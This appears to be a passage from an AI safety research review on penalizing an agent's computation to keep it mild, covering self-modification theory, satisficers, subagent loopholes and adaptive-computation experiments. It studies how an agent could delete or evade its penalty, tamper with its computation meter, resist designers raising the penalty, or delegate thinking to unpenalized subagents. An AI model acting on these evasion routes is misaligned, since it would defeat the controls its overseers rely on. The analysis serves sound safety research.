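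The penalty is meant to stop BoMAI from using dangerous models of the world, in which outside events affect the current reward. Each model BoMAI considers has ℓ cells of memory for events during an episode and unlimited memory for events between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A dangerous model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, and Cohen and colleagues assume that this takes extra memory. If it takes 20 more cells and β is 0.5, a dangerous model starts with about a millionth of the weight of a harmless one. Given this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

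The penalty does not make BoMAI weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often, and they expect it to do far better. The penalty applies only to the memory each world model uses. BoMAI can still compare an enormous number of models and plan optimally without penalty, which takes so much computation that nobody could run it.

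To support their assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for simulated environments, and found that those in larger environments used more memory. This result supports the general idea that modeling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test whether an accurate model of a sealed room can leave out the world beyond it. The proof also covers only the long run, and they give informal reasons for expecting BoMAI to be safe before then. Even a harmless BoMAI would have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

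## Theory of penalized agents that can modify themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own program might delete the penalty on its thinking. It might also keep the penalty and learn to get better results for the same penalty. These possibilities should be analyzed separately, because an agent with a strong incentive to keep its penalty can still become more capable.

### Keeping the penalty

Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will usually protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self pursues them too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and its policy for the next step, which can be any computer program. The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts future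 utility, so that utility arriving one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Whether such an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Consider Kinniment's agent, which pays 0.02 for each plan it examines and ends up with 0.8 per problem on average. Suppose it could delete the penalty, and that the new version would examine 100 plans per problem and find one worth 0.99 on average. Everitt and colleagues' three types of agent would respond differently:

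- A realistic agent predicts what the new version will do and judges the result by its present goal. By that goal the 100 plans would cost 2, for a net value of about −1, so the agent keeps the penalty.
- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time. The new version would count 0.99 and subtract nothing, so the agent deletes the penalty. It would do better still to give itself a goal that assigns full utility to everything.
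- An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it installs. It is indifferent to the change and might delete the penalty by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that are also optimal for its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. This result helps a designer only if the current penalty covers the new version's thinking. If the penalty covers only the current program, the agent would treat the new version's thinking as unpenalized, just as it might treat the thinking of another agent it had built.

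Designers can't assume that training produces a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change its own goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work on conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward, one of which is that the agent evaluates its plans by its current reward function.

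A realistic agent will also resist its designers if they set the penalty on thinking too low and later try to raise it, because the modified agent would search too little by the standard of its current goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent interfering with the information its goal depends on. Everitt and colleagues note that a chess-playing agent that refuses to change its goal might still alter the chess program to report wins. A penalized agent might similarly alter the meter that counts its computation.

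Everitt and colleagues' theorem also assumes that utility depends on the agent's actions and observations, and not on which policy it has installed. Two programs that act identically and see the same things must then have the same utility, even if one does a thousand times as much computation. A cognition penalty violates this assumption because it gives the program that computes more a lower utility. Showing the agent a meter reading of its computation as an observation would not help, because the model also assumes that observations don't depend on which policy is running.

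The central idea probably holds without the assumption, since an agent that judges every change by its present goal has no reason to make a change that scores worse. But the agent is no longer indifferent between programs that behave alike, and now has a reason to replace its program with one that computes less.

### Satisficers that become maximizers

Reflective consistency is a weaker requirement than reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that chooses the same way, even if it would also approve of building other kinds. According to *Mild optimization*, satisficers are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

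Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, explains why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. Whatever strategy the satisficer is considering, a maximizer in its place would expect at least as many paperclips, because it would never choose an option with a lower expected total. Becoming a maximizer is therefore an acceptable way to reach the target. It is also the easier way if the original strategy is complicated and the agent can rewrite itself easily. An agent penalized for thinking would have even more reason to choose the easier way.

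One commenter described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and so expect nine before the toss, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

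In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong concludes that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent. This conclusion differs from that of *Mild optimization* because the result depends on the satisficer's circumstances. A satisficer approves of agents like itself whenever they would meet its target, and in the game show they don't.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong had put the target outside the utility function, where an agent will treat it as an obstacle. If Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would have no reason to change herself. Armstrong replied that she would then already be a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

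Kinniment's agent is a maximizer of this kind, since it stops searching only when the penalty for considering another plan would outweigh the benefit. It would therefore do worse by its own standard if it changed itself into an agent that always looked for the best plan. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that such an agent might be reflectively stable by default, because its mildness doesn't depend on a special decision rule.

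Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers an agent that tries to keep its expected utility within a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Plain maximization might take it above the range, so it can't simply turn into a maximizer. But limiting the results an agent aims for does not limit what it is able to do, since this agent can still work out a perfect plan and then carry it out only half the time. Armstrong acknowledges that the design is hardly better than a satisficer and calls it "highly unstable". The agent might also avoid learning things that would push its expectations out of the range.

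A quantilizer has a somewhat better defense, because if its default policy would almost never build a maximizer, the quantilizer is also unlikely to build one in a single decision.

### How capability rises while the penalty stays

Kinniment's agent prefers to keep its penalty, but it would also prefer to examine plans more efficiently. Suppose the designers penalize each unit of computation, and a one-time effort to improve the agent's search routine would cut the computation needed per plan to a quarter. The penalty for examining a plan would then fall from 0.02 to 0.005, although the penalty per unit of computation would stay the same.

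As in the earlier example, the agent then examines twice as many plans and gains 0.1 per decision. If it loses 5 by investing, the value of five perfect plans, it recovers the loss after 50 decisions. An agent that expects to make more than 50 decisions should therefore invest.

The agent never changes its goal, and a realistic agent would approve of every step. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of modification as a reason not to punish self-modification in general, since it might save computation time while leaving behavior essentially the same. In a penalized agent the behavior does change, because the agent uses part of the saved time to search more. The designers would have to quadruple the penalty per unit of computation to bring the agent back to its old level, and the agent would resist that.

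The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists efficiency among the drives that Omohundro expected in self-improving systems. An agent with limited computing power will look for better algorithms because they let it achieve more. A cognition penalty gives an agent a reason to do the same even if it has computing power to spare.

How much the agent gains depends on the plans available. The table shows the results for the three distributions of plan values from the discussion of search, again assuming that each improvement cuts the penalty per plan to a quarter and incurs a penalty of 5.

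| Plan values | Gain per decision, 0.02 to 0.005 | Decisions needed to repay 5 | Gain per decision, 0.005 to 0.00125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 150 | 1 | 600 |

When plan values have an upper limit, each improvement adds less than the last. A third one would add only 0.025 per decision and take 200 decisions to make up for the initial loss. With heavy-tailed values, each improvement adds four times as much as the one before, so the agent's incentive to continue grows. A low upper limit on utility therefore slows self-improvement more than the penalty does.

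Kinniment describes a related danger, in which an agent happens to find flaws in the penalty. Each flaw lets it avoid part of the penalty for thinking, so it searches more and finds the next flaw sooner. Kinniment warns that this could cause sharp transitions from mild behavior to maximizing.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw to cut the penalty rate to a quarter of its current value, and the agent always adopts such a plan when it finds one. At a penalty rate of 0.02, the agent examines five plans per problem, so it finds the first flaw after about 200 problems. It then examines ten plans per problem and finds the next flaw after about 100 more, and the interval keeps halving with each flaw. After about 400 problems it has found eight flaws, and the penalty rate is 1/65,536 of its original value. If the agent had kept examining five plans per problem, finding eight flaws would have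 taken about 1,600 problems.

### When a cheaper method isn't worth finding

An agent with a short future has little reason to accept a loss now for later gains. If its designers will replace it after 40 decisions, it won't recover a loss that takes 50 decisions to make up. Discounting has a similar effect. At γ = 0.9, gaining 0.1 on every future decision is worth at most 1 today, so the agent would not give up 5 for it. It would do so only if γ were above about 0.98.

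The penalty can also discourage research, if it applies to research. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, 250 steps of research incur a total penalty of 5. An improvement that takes 10,000 steps to find would incur 200, and the agent would need 2,000 decisions to recover that. Raising the penalty to 0.08 per step increases the total for the research to 800. Cutting this higher rate to a quarter would save the agent 0.2 per decision, so it would now need 4,000 decisions to recover the total.

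If the research escapes the penalty, a higher penalty rate has the opposite effect. The agent gains 0.2 per decision instead of 0.1 and incurs no penalty for the discovery. The research might escape the penalty if the agent can use methods that other people publish, or if it does the research under the heading of a task that its designers exempted. A designer who raises the rate to make the agent weaker would then give it a stronger motive to find such an exemption.

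Finally, there may be no method that gets the agent the same results with less computation. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that an intelligent system can't improve its predictions very far by changing its algorithms, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If so, a penalty on search steps would work fairly well, but a penalty on time would not, because faster hardware reduces the time a search takes but not the number of steps.

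Developers have since found many methods that need less compute. In November, Willison (2026) quoted a statement about "compute multipliers" at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to the statement, each new multiplier adds to the effect of the earlier ones, and Claude will eventually discover them by itself. The prediction about Claude is a company's forecast about its own product, but the multipliers its staff have already found are evidence against the idea that algorithms have little room to improve.

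### Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best choice, but an agent penalized for thinking often can't. It stops comparing possible successors once the penalty for further checking would outweigh the likely gain, so it may install one that is slightly worse than the best. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyzes how much harm small errors can do over time.

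They use the same model of self-modification and consider four kinds of imperfect agent. In the table, ε is the size of the error and t is the step. The examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the most an agent could lose is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The impatient agent's error is instead a wrong discount factor. It uses γ = 0.9 when the correct value, γ*, is 0.99, so it could lose up to 100.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Example |
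|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices fall short of the best by up to ε | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 |
| Its utility function is off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Its predictions of the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| It discounts the future too heavily | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), with k = −1/log₂ γ | 87 out of 100 |

The impatient agent can lose so much because it cares as much about roughly the first seven steps as about everything afterwards, so it would give up the whole future for a slightly better start. It would do this whether or not it could modify itself. The losses of the agents with wrong utilities or wrong predictions don't depend on self-modification either. Each of these agents chooses perfectly given its own goals and beliefs, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse.

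Self-modification adds a new danger only for an agent whose choices are imperfect. A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1)δ at step 1, and the first version of the agent may allow it if this discounted loss is no more than ε. The largest loss it may allow at step t is therefore ε/γ^(t−1), which grows with t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this loss is 0.1 at about step 23 and 1 at about step 45. It reaches the maximum of 10 at about step 67, when the agent may be earning nothing.

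Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can do nearly this badly. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it works and nothing for each step it is idle, and each version installs the next. The first 66 versions work and all later ones are idle. Measured from step 1, the idleness reduces the total value by less than 0.01, so the first version counts as almost perfect. An agent that made errors of the same size but couldn't modify itself would stay within 0.01 of the best possible result at every step.

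More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the maximum loss is 100, and the bound doesn't reach it until about step 917. The bound also applies only on average over the agent's possible observations. If an observation has a probability of one in 1,000, the agent might install a successor that forfeits all later utility whenever that observation occurs. At γ = 0.9, the loss would be 9 in that case but only 0.009 in expectation.

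If ε is zero, the bound is also zero, and Tětek and colleagues recover Everitt's theorem with a small correction. They show that it holds with probability 1, but not in every case. For agents with several imperfections, they add the separate losses to get an overall bound.

The result describes an agent whose performance declines as it drifts, with nothing to hold it at a low level of capability. The bound measures utility lost by the standard of the original goal. An idle successor loses that utility, but so does a highly capable one that pursues something else and could even have dropped the penalty on thinking. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that real agents might deteriorate much more slowly, or not at all.

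They also assume, like Everitt and colleagues, that utility doesn't depend on self-modification, so their bounds don't directly cover an agent penalized for computation. They suggest studying utility functions that do depend on self-modification as a possible safeguard. They also suggest replacing their fixed limit on errors with Ortega and colleagues' theory of bounded rationality, in which an agent is penalized for departing from a default policy.

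Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose directly limiting what an agent may become. A model with more capacity can fit more patterns, but if an agent can keep increasing its capacity, changes that look worthwhile at each step may leave it unable to learn tasks it could learn before. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to keep its ability to learn only if the capacity it can reach has a fixed limit. They would therefore allow a modification only if it improves results on validation data and keeps capacity under a cap. The cap doesn't rely on the agent's goal, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from building a faster search routine, because a routine can use less computation without fitting more patterns.

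### The cost of predicting a successor

*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026) argues that some agents would restrain their own self-improvement because a changed successor is hard to predict. The argument applies to agents based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Such an agent minimizes the sum of risk and ambiguity instead of maximizing utility. Risk is the KL divergence of the observations it expects from the observations it prefers. Ambiguity is its uncertainty about what it would observe in each state of the world.

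The agent's model of the world has four parts: how states produce observations (perception), how actions change states, which observations the agent prefers, and what state it probably starts in. To predict a successor exactly, the agent would have to run the successor's entire computation. That takes too much energy, so it makes an estimate instead. Buteau argues that the remaining uncertainty grows at least as fast as the square of the change in perception.

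Doubling the size of a change would therefore at least quadruple the penalty. A series of changes in one direction would have an even larger penalty, because the original agent has to predict successors that are further and further from itself. If the first small change has a penalty of 1, the tenth has a penalty of 100, and the ten penalties add up to 385. This would be the kind of steepening cognition penalty that Kulveit wanted, without anyone having to design it.

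But the penalty mainly discourages the wrong changes for keeping an agent weak. Only changes in perception add ambiguity, while changes in the other three parts add risk. Buteau's lower bound on that risk holds only if the agent already expects to get roughly what it prefers. In Buteau's tests of toy agents with up to 1,738 parameters, a large change in preferences added 0.0068 nats of risk on average for agents with accurate models. A large change in the model of how actions work added 0.000017 nats, too little to distinguish from noise.

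An agent would improve that weakly protected part of the model to plan better. In a further test, Buteau repeatedly generated 80 random changes and kept the one that gave the agent the most control over its future observations. The selected changes were concentrated in the model of how actions work and added almost no ambiguity, so what Buteau calls the "ambiguity brake" did little to restrain the agent's pursuit of control. The risk grew but remained very small.

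The brake on self-modification has no effect on a switch to the faster search routine. Buteau measures the size of a modification by how far it moves the four parts of the model, and a routine that does the same calculation in a quarter of the steps moves none of them.

The claim that uncertainty must grow with the square of the change is also less well supported than the tests suggest. Buteau's main measurement is the KL divergence between the old and new versions of perception. For any two similar distributions, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them. The tests confirm this mathematical relationship, but they can't show that an agent has to remain so uncertain. An agent might reduce its uncertainty by trying a successor on sample problems or finding a way to simulate it with less computation.

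Buteau names several other limits. The theory doesn't cover today's deep-learning systems, which don't work by active inference. The brake resists changes in every direction, including corrections that would improve the agent's goals. It weakens by a factor of 100 to 400 when an agent expects to fall far short of its preferences, as an agent deliberately kept weak by its designers might well do. The tests measured the penalty an agent would foresee, but not whether that penalty changes its choice. Buteau proposes to check this by letting an agent choose among ready-made successors and seeing whether it avoids the more distant ones.

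A penalty on thinking makes an agent examine its successors less carefully. Tětek and colleagues' reasoning implies that this makes self-modification more dangerous, while Buteau's implies that it makes the agent more reluctant to try. Which conclusion holds depends on whether the agent dislikes uncertainty itself, and an agent that maximizes expected utility does not. Suppose such an agent thinks a new search routine has a 60% chance of raising its utility by 0.1 per decision and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.05. The expected gain is 0.04 per decision, so the agent would need 125 decisions to recover an initial loss of 5, instead of the 50 it would need if the gain of 0.1 were certain. An agent that expects to make thousands of decisions would still adopt the routine.

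## Arguments about delegation and whose thinking is charged

If a penalty covers only an agent's own thinking, the agent can have something else do the thinking and be penalized only for asking. It may therefore delegate work even to a slower or more wasteful thinker.

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) describes how an AI instructed to "achieve X using only this many computer cycles" can get around the limit by building a subagent, another agent that works towards the AI's goal but has no limit on cycles. The AI has to stay within its own limit only until the subagent is running. Armstrong adds that limits on energy fail in the same way, and that switching off the original AI afterwards accomplishes little.

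In the model of random plans in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an agent that is penalized 0.02 for each plan it examines ends up with 0.8 per problem. Suppose it could build a successor with no penalty, which examines 100 plans and finds one worth 0.99 on average, a gain of 0.19 per problem. If designing the successor takes 250 steps of thought, each penalized 0.02, the agent recovers the total penalty of 5 after 27 problems. If the agent can instead copy itself without the penalty in five steps, it recovers the penalty of 0.1 on the first problem.

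A higher penalty per step increases the total penalty for designing a successor, but it also increases the benefit of having one. At 0.08 per step, the design work incurs a penalty of 20. Without a successor, the agent would end up with only 0.6 per problem, so a successor adds 0.39 per problem and offsets the design penalty after 52 problems. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* recommends making an agent short-sighted, partly to discourage it from taking time to become more intelligent. That might stop a project that takes 27 problems to produce a net gain, but not a copy that produces one immediately.

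### Where the thinking can go

A definition of the agent's own thinking has to include the thinking of its successors, their successors, and any intelligent subsystems inside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent may start up such subsystems while reasoning, and must keep them weak, contained or aligned with its goals. Measuring computation on the agent's hardware would count those subsystems but miss a successor running elsewhere.

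Kulveit's proposal did not specify where "the system" ends, which matters when an agent rents computers. If the system includes only the agent's own machine, the penalty misses work sent to a data center. If it includes every machine the agent contacts, the penalty also covers computation that the data center does for other customers. The definition should count only the work that the agent's request causes.

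Delegation to people is harder to handle. An agent that persuades an engineer to solve a problem is penalized only for composing the message. But if the penalty also covers the engineer's thinking, it discourages the agent from consulting anyone. Kulveit's list of safeguards also includes making the agent unsure of its task so that it will ask people questions, and the penalty would discourage those questions. Kinniment describes the difficulty as making an agent responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors without making it responsible for all future human thinking.

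The agent can also use a tool prepared in advance, such as a table of answers. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, treats users and tools as the same kind of mathematical object and identifies the agent as whichever one sets the goal. This suggests charging the goal-setter for every step, including its tool's steps. But Krakauer argues that goal-setting can pass to the tool. In the model, this happens when the goal is uncertain and the tool is better than the user at choosing what to do and no worse at remembering and calculating. The rule would then charge a different party from the one the designers intended.

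Krakauer's model measures a user's competence by what the user can still do without the tool, and predicts that this competence declines as the user hands over more steps. The model is about people, but if a penalty taught an AI agent to rely on tools, testing the agent without them could make it look much weaker than it is with them.

Designers could try to close every loophole by defining computation very broadly. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) argues that any physical process can be a computation if it contributes to an agent's behavior. When a robot hand turns an object, for example, the mechanics of the hand do part of the computing and a digital controller does the rest. A penalty on everything that contributes would be hard to escape, but it would also penalize the agent for using springs and weather forecasts. Armstrong observes that even a pile of rocks with water running through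 it could be a slow computer.

The definition therefore has to count only thinking that happens because of the agent. To apply it, designers would have to compare the actual world with one in which the agent had acted differently. Impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing the world or gaining power over it, already use this kind of comparison.

### The second robot

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) analyzes how a subagent can defeat an impact penalty. It focuses mainly on attainable utility preservation, which measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve other goals if it tried.

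In one case, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks each turn. A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 moves but passes a red button. The designers use closeness to the red button as a stand-in for power. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized whenever it could reach that button in fewer than eight. If the penalty is heavy, the robot takes a winding 28-move corridor that stays farther from the red button.

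If each turn of delay cuts the reward by 5%, the long route is worth 0.24. But the robot has the parts for a second robot beside it. If it assembles them in six turns and the second robot walks the short corridor in nine, the reward is 0.46. Along the corridor, the second robot comes within one move of the red button. The penalty stays at zero because it applies only to the first robot, which is still eight moves away. Building the second robot is worth more than taking the long route as long as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

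The first robot also has to avoid a penalty while it builds the second. Before attaching the second robot's legs, it programs that robot to do nothing until the first robot is clearly not heading for the red button. The penalty depends on what would happen if the first robot did head for the button. In that case the second robot would stand still, so the first robot's measured power never changes.

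This trick requires the first robot to give up some control. If the second robot obeyed its command to go south, the first robot could get the red button pressed in one move, and the penalty would apply. The second robot also can't step on the red button on its own initiative, because the first robot could then get the button pressed by waiting. The subagent therefore gets around the limit on gaining a power, but not the limit on using it.

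Even that restriction can disappear if the designers choose a different comparison. Some impact penalties compare the current situation with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing, so the two situations are identical and the penalty stays at zero.

A cognition penalty has the same central flaw if it names one particular agent, and copying the penalty into the successor doesn't necessarily help. In the comments on an *Appendix* to the same series, Armstrong explains that a subagent with exactly the original goal still has a penalty that refers to the first agent. Similarly, a successor that inherits a penalty on "computation by program A" has a reason to keep A from thinking but no reason to think less itself.

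In other respects, delegation is easier under a cognition penalty. The first agent can keep control, since giving orders and reading answers takes little thought. There is also no equivalent of the red button, which the second robot still had to avoid. But an agent under a cognition penalty is penalized for the thinking it does to design a successor, whereas the robot could assemble its helper without incurring the impact penalty.

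Armstrong finds that penalties on changes to the world itself are harder to evade, because they apply whoever makes the change. The equivalent for cognition would be a penalty on all computation anywhere, which would give the agent a reason to switch off other people's computers. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that one way to remove the loophole from the impact penalty would similarly give the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming too capable.

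In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that identifying a subagent in general is an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem. The reply was that designers need only recognize the starting state and penalize departures from it, including those the subagent causes, without identifying the subagent. That may work for physical side effects such as broken vases, but it works for thinking only if the designers can measure computation wherever it happens.

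### Mildness as protection

A commenter asked Kinniment why the agent wouldn't just build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment expected any real penalty to have loopholes like this, but replied that even a flawed penalty can keep the agent from exploiting them, because a mild agent usually settles on an ordinary plan before it finds a loophole.

The protection this gives depends on how common delegation is among the acceptable plans. The earlier figure of 0.5% per problem is for the case where one plan in 1,000 evades the penalty. If one plan in 20 does so by delegating, the figure rises to 25%. Asking another program is a fairly obvious idea, so the higher figure may be more accurate for an agent that works with software.

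The protection also lasts only as long as the penalty it protects. A single complete escape removes the agent's reason for mildness, and on the next step it searches as hard as it can. If the chance of escape is a constant 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one escape is 63% after 1,000 steps and 99.3% after 5,000. To keep the total under 1% over 5,000 steps, designers would need to reduce the chance per step to about one in 500,000. An agent that stops for good after ten steps would stay within 1% even at 0.1% per step. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that does one short task than for one that runs for years.

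The agent's chance of finding an escape may rise over time, since each partial escape helps it find the next one sooner. Designers can respond by closing loopholes, but the agent may suddenly start finding them faster than designers can close them. Suppose an agent with no open loopholes finds one every 200 problems on average, each open loophole doubles the rate at which it finds more, and designers take an average of 50 problems to close each one.

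| Open loopholes | New ones found per 100 problems | Closed per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 |

The designers stay ahead until four loopholes are open, and at five they fall behind for good unless they work faster. If they started with a quarter of the penalty, the agent would find loopholes twice as fast and the designers would fall behind at three. Kinniment warns that a change in the penalty's strength or in the rewards an agent expects could cause sharp shifts in behavior that are hard to anticipate, and doesn't expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents mild.

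### Charging for time, results or disorder

Linsefors's penalty on physical time covers delegated work, but an agent that rents 1,000 computers for an hour receives the same penalty as an agent that rents one for an hour.

A commenter on that proposal also objected that the agent could build a subagent and turn itself off. If the utility function gives full value to a world in which success is already assured, the agent could spend an hour on this and leave the subagent working for years. Linsefors's definition of "off" required all subagents and successors to be off as well, but someone would still have to recognize them.

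The same commenter suggested rewarding the agent only for what it has achieved by the time it stops. The agent then gains nothing from work that a subagent finishes later, but it can still gain from a subagent that works quickly. With a penalty of 0.01 per hour, a subagent that cuts a 50-hour job to five hours reduces the agent's penalty by 0.45. The agent's reward does not ensure that this subagent stops when the agent does.

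A commenter on Kinniment's post proposed penalizing the use of negentropy, which is roughly the order that physical processes use up. Computers and brains both use it up, so the commenter thought this penalty would make the system "genuinely bounded". However, Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade.

Which view is right depends on whose negentropy the penalty covers. A limit on what the AI itself uses leaves out its subagents. A penalty on all negentropy use would include them, but it would also include sunlight falling on a desert, so designers would have to subtract everything that would have happened without the agent. It would also cover physical work. An agent that moves freight might be penalized far more for burning fuel than for planning the route, so the penalty would do little to limit its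 planning.

### Charging successors too

The most direct fix is for an agent's own objective to penalize its successors' thinking as well as its own. If each successor only has a separate penalty in its own objective, the first agent can still delegate thinking to it without penalty.

This requires a definition of a successor, and Armstrong doubts that such a definition exists. It is unclear, for example, whether a corporation counts as a subagent, or whether a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate do. Armstrong's best suggestion in 2015 was to look for things that plan and react to events. An agent that knew this definition could build subagents that don't count as reactive under it.

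The 2016 post tries to define subagents by the information they process. In its example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the others. Clippy will be asleep when a voice announces the right door, so it leaves a robot to act for it. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens always succeeds. This difference shows that the listening robot used the announcement, which contains 6.6 bits of information.

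A penalty on how much the choice of door depends on the announcement would be the same whether Clippy or the robot listened. But Armstrong then adds a guard to the example. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while an unarmed robot has to bargain, which takes far more intelligence. The amount of thinking behind a result therefore depends on the means available, so an observer can't infer it from the result alone. Armstrong expected the definition to fail "without something more".

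Later formal work mostly assumes that designers can already identify a new agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to change a goal so that an agent accepts updates to it, and how to pass this property on to every agent descended from that one. The method penalizes creating an agent without the property by more than the creator could ever gain from doing so. A similar penalty could discourage an agent from creating successors that lack a cognition penalty. But Hudson's theorem assumes a known list of actions that create agents without the required property. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an unsuitable goal, which would leave out hiring an existing model.

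Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent an explicit "spawn" action and requires every new agent to inherit its creator's values. But an agent might delegate the same work through an ordinary request to a remote server without it counting as spawning. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Counting computation is easier than predicting behavior because a meter can add up steps as they happen, but someone still has to make sure it covers the right programs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) still lists as a research goal a formal model of how policies, budgets and constraints interact, and raises the question of which constraints a subgoal inherits.

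Other theories of agents don't settle which computation belongs to the agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) attributes goals and beliefs to a system from its behavior, but doesn't claim that the system reasons about them, and leaves groups of interacting systems to future work. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation that its environment carries out. It describes the agent's capabilities by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behavior. That length doesn't show how much computation the agent did or had others do.

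*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, comes closest to providing what a cognition penalty needs. The theory derives which computations the universe is running from a hypothesis about computations and physical states. A goal can then refer to a computation wherever it runs, including on a rented machine. In the original version, an agent could not prefer that a computation not run, which ruled out a penalty on thinking. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, posted in 2025, removes that restriction.

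The theory also helps locate the agent's program in the physical world, so a penalty could in principle cover every copy of it. But the penalty would not cover a successor that solves the same problems with a different program. Designers could instead penalize every program that searches for ways to achieve the agent's goal, but that would also cover a person working on the same problem.

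## Experiments with game-playing agents that pay for computation

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the method that Kinniment pointed to for letting a neural network control how long it computes. In most of the experiments, a network could repeat the same calculation up to 100 times on one input. Each repetition also produced a number between 0 and 1, and the network stopped once these numbers summed to at least 0.99. Training minimized the network's errors plus a penalty of roughly τ per repetition.

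One task was to say whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single step were wrong almost 40% of the time, little better than guessing. With the penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell below 5%. In a task with chains of logical operations, a high τ reduced the networks to one step, and they then did no better than networks that couldn't repeat a step. But in an addition task, the networks solved the problem at every τ tested. At the highest values they took about one step per digit, so the penalty removed only wasted steps there. Graves found that the networks' behavior was quite sensitive to τ and that it wasn't obvious how to choose a good value.

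The results also depended on exactly what was penalized. One variant penalized the average stopping time implied by the network's stopping probabilities instead of the number of steps it took. The networks learned to keep this average low by putting most of the probability on the first step, but they kept computing. They made the last step's output so large that it dominated the final answer despite its low probability.

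In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) replaced the penalty per step with a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's distribution of stopping times and a default one. On the odd-or-even task, the network failed only when the default averaged about one step. When the default averaged ten, the network solved the task and settled at about three. Networks trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries were almost perfectly accurate on lists with 49 to 96, where they took about five steps. The penalty influenced how many steps the networks learned to take in training, but it didn't stop them from taking more on harder problems.

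*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet-style training often collapsed to a nearly fixed stopping point on binary addition.

Similar mechanisms now appear in looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one such model, Ouro, whose trained stopping mechanism gave the best accuracy at every computing budget in its developers' tests. But Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that Ouro's released code runs every loop before selecting which loop's output to use, so it saves no computation.

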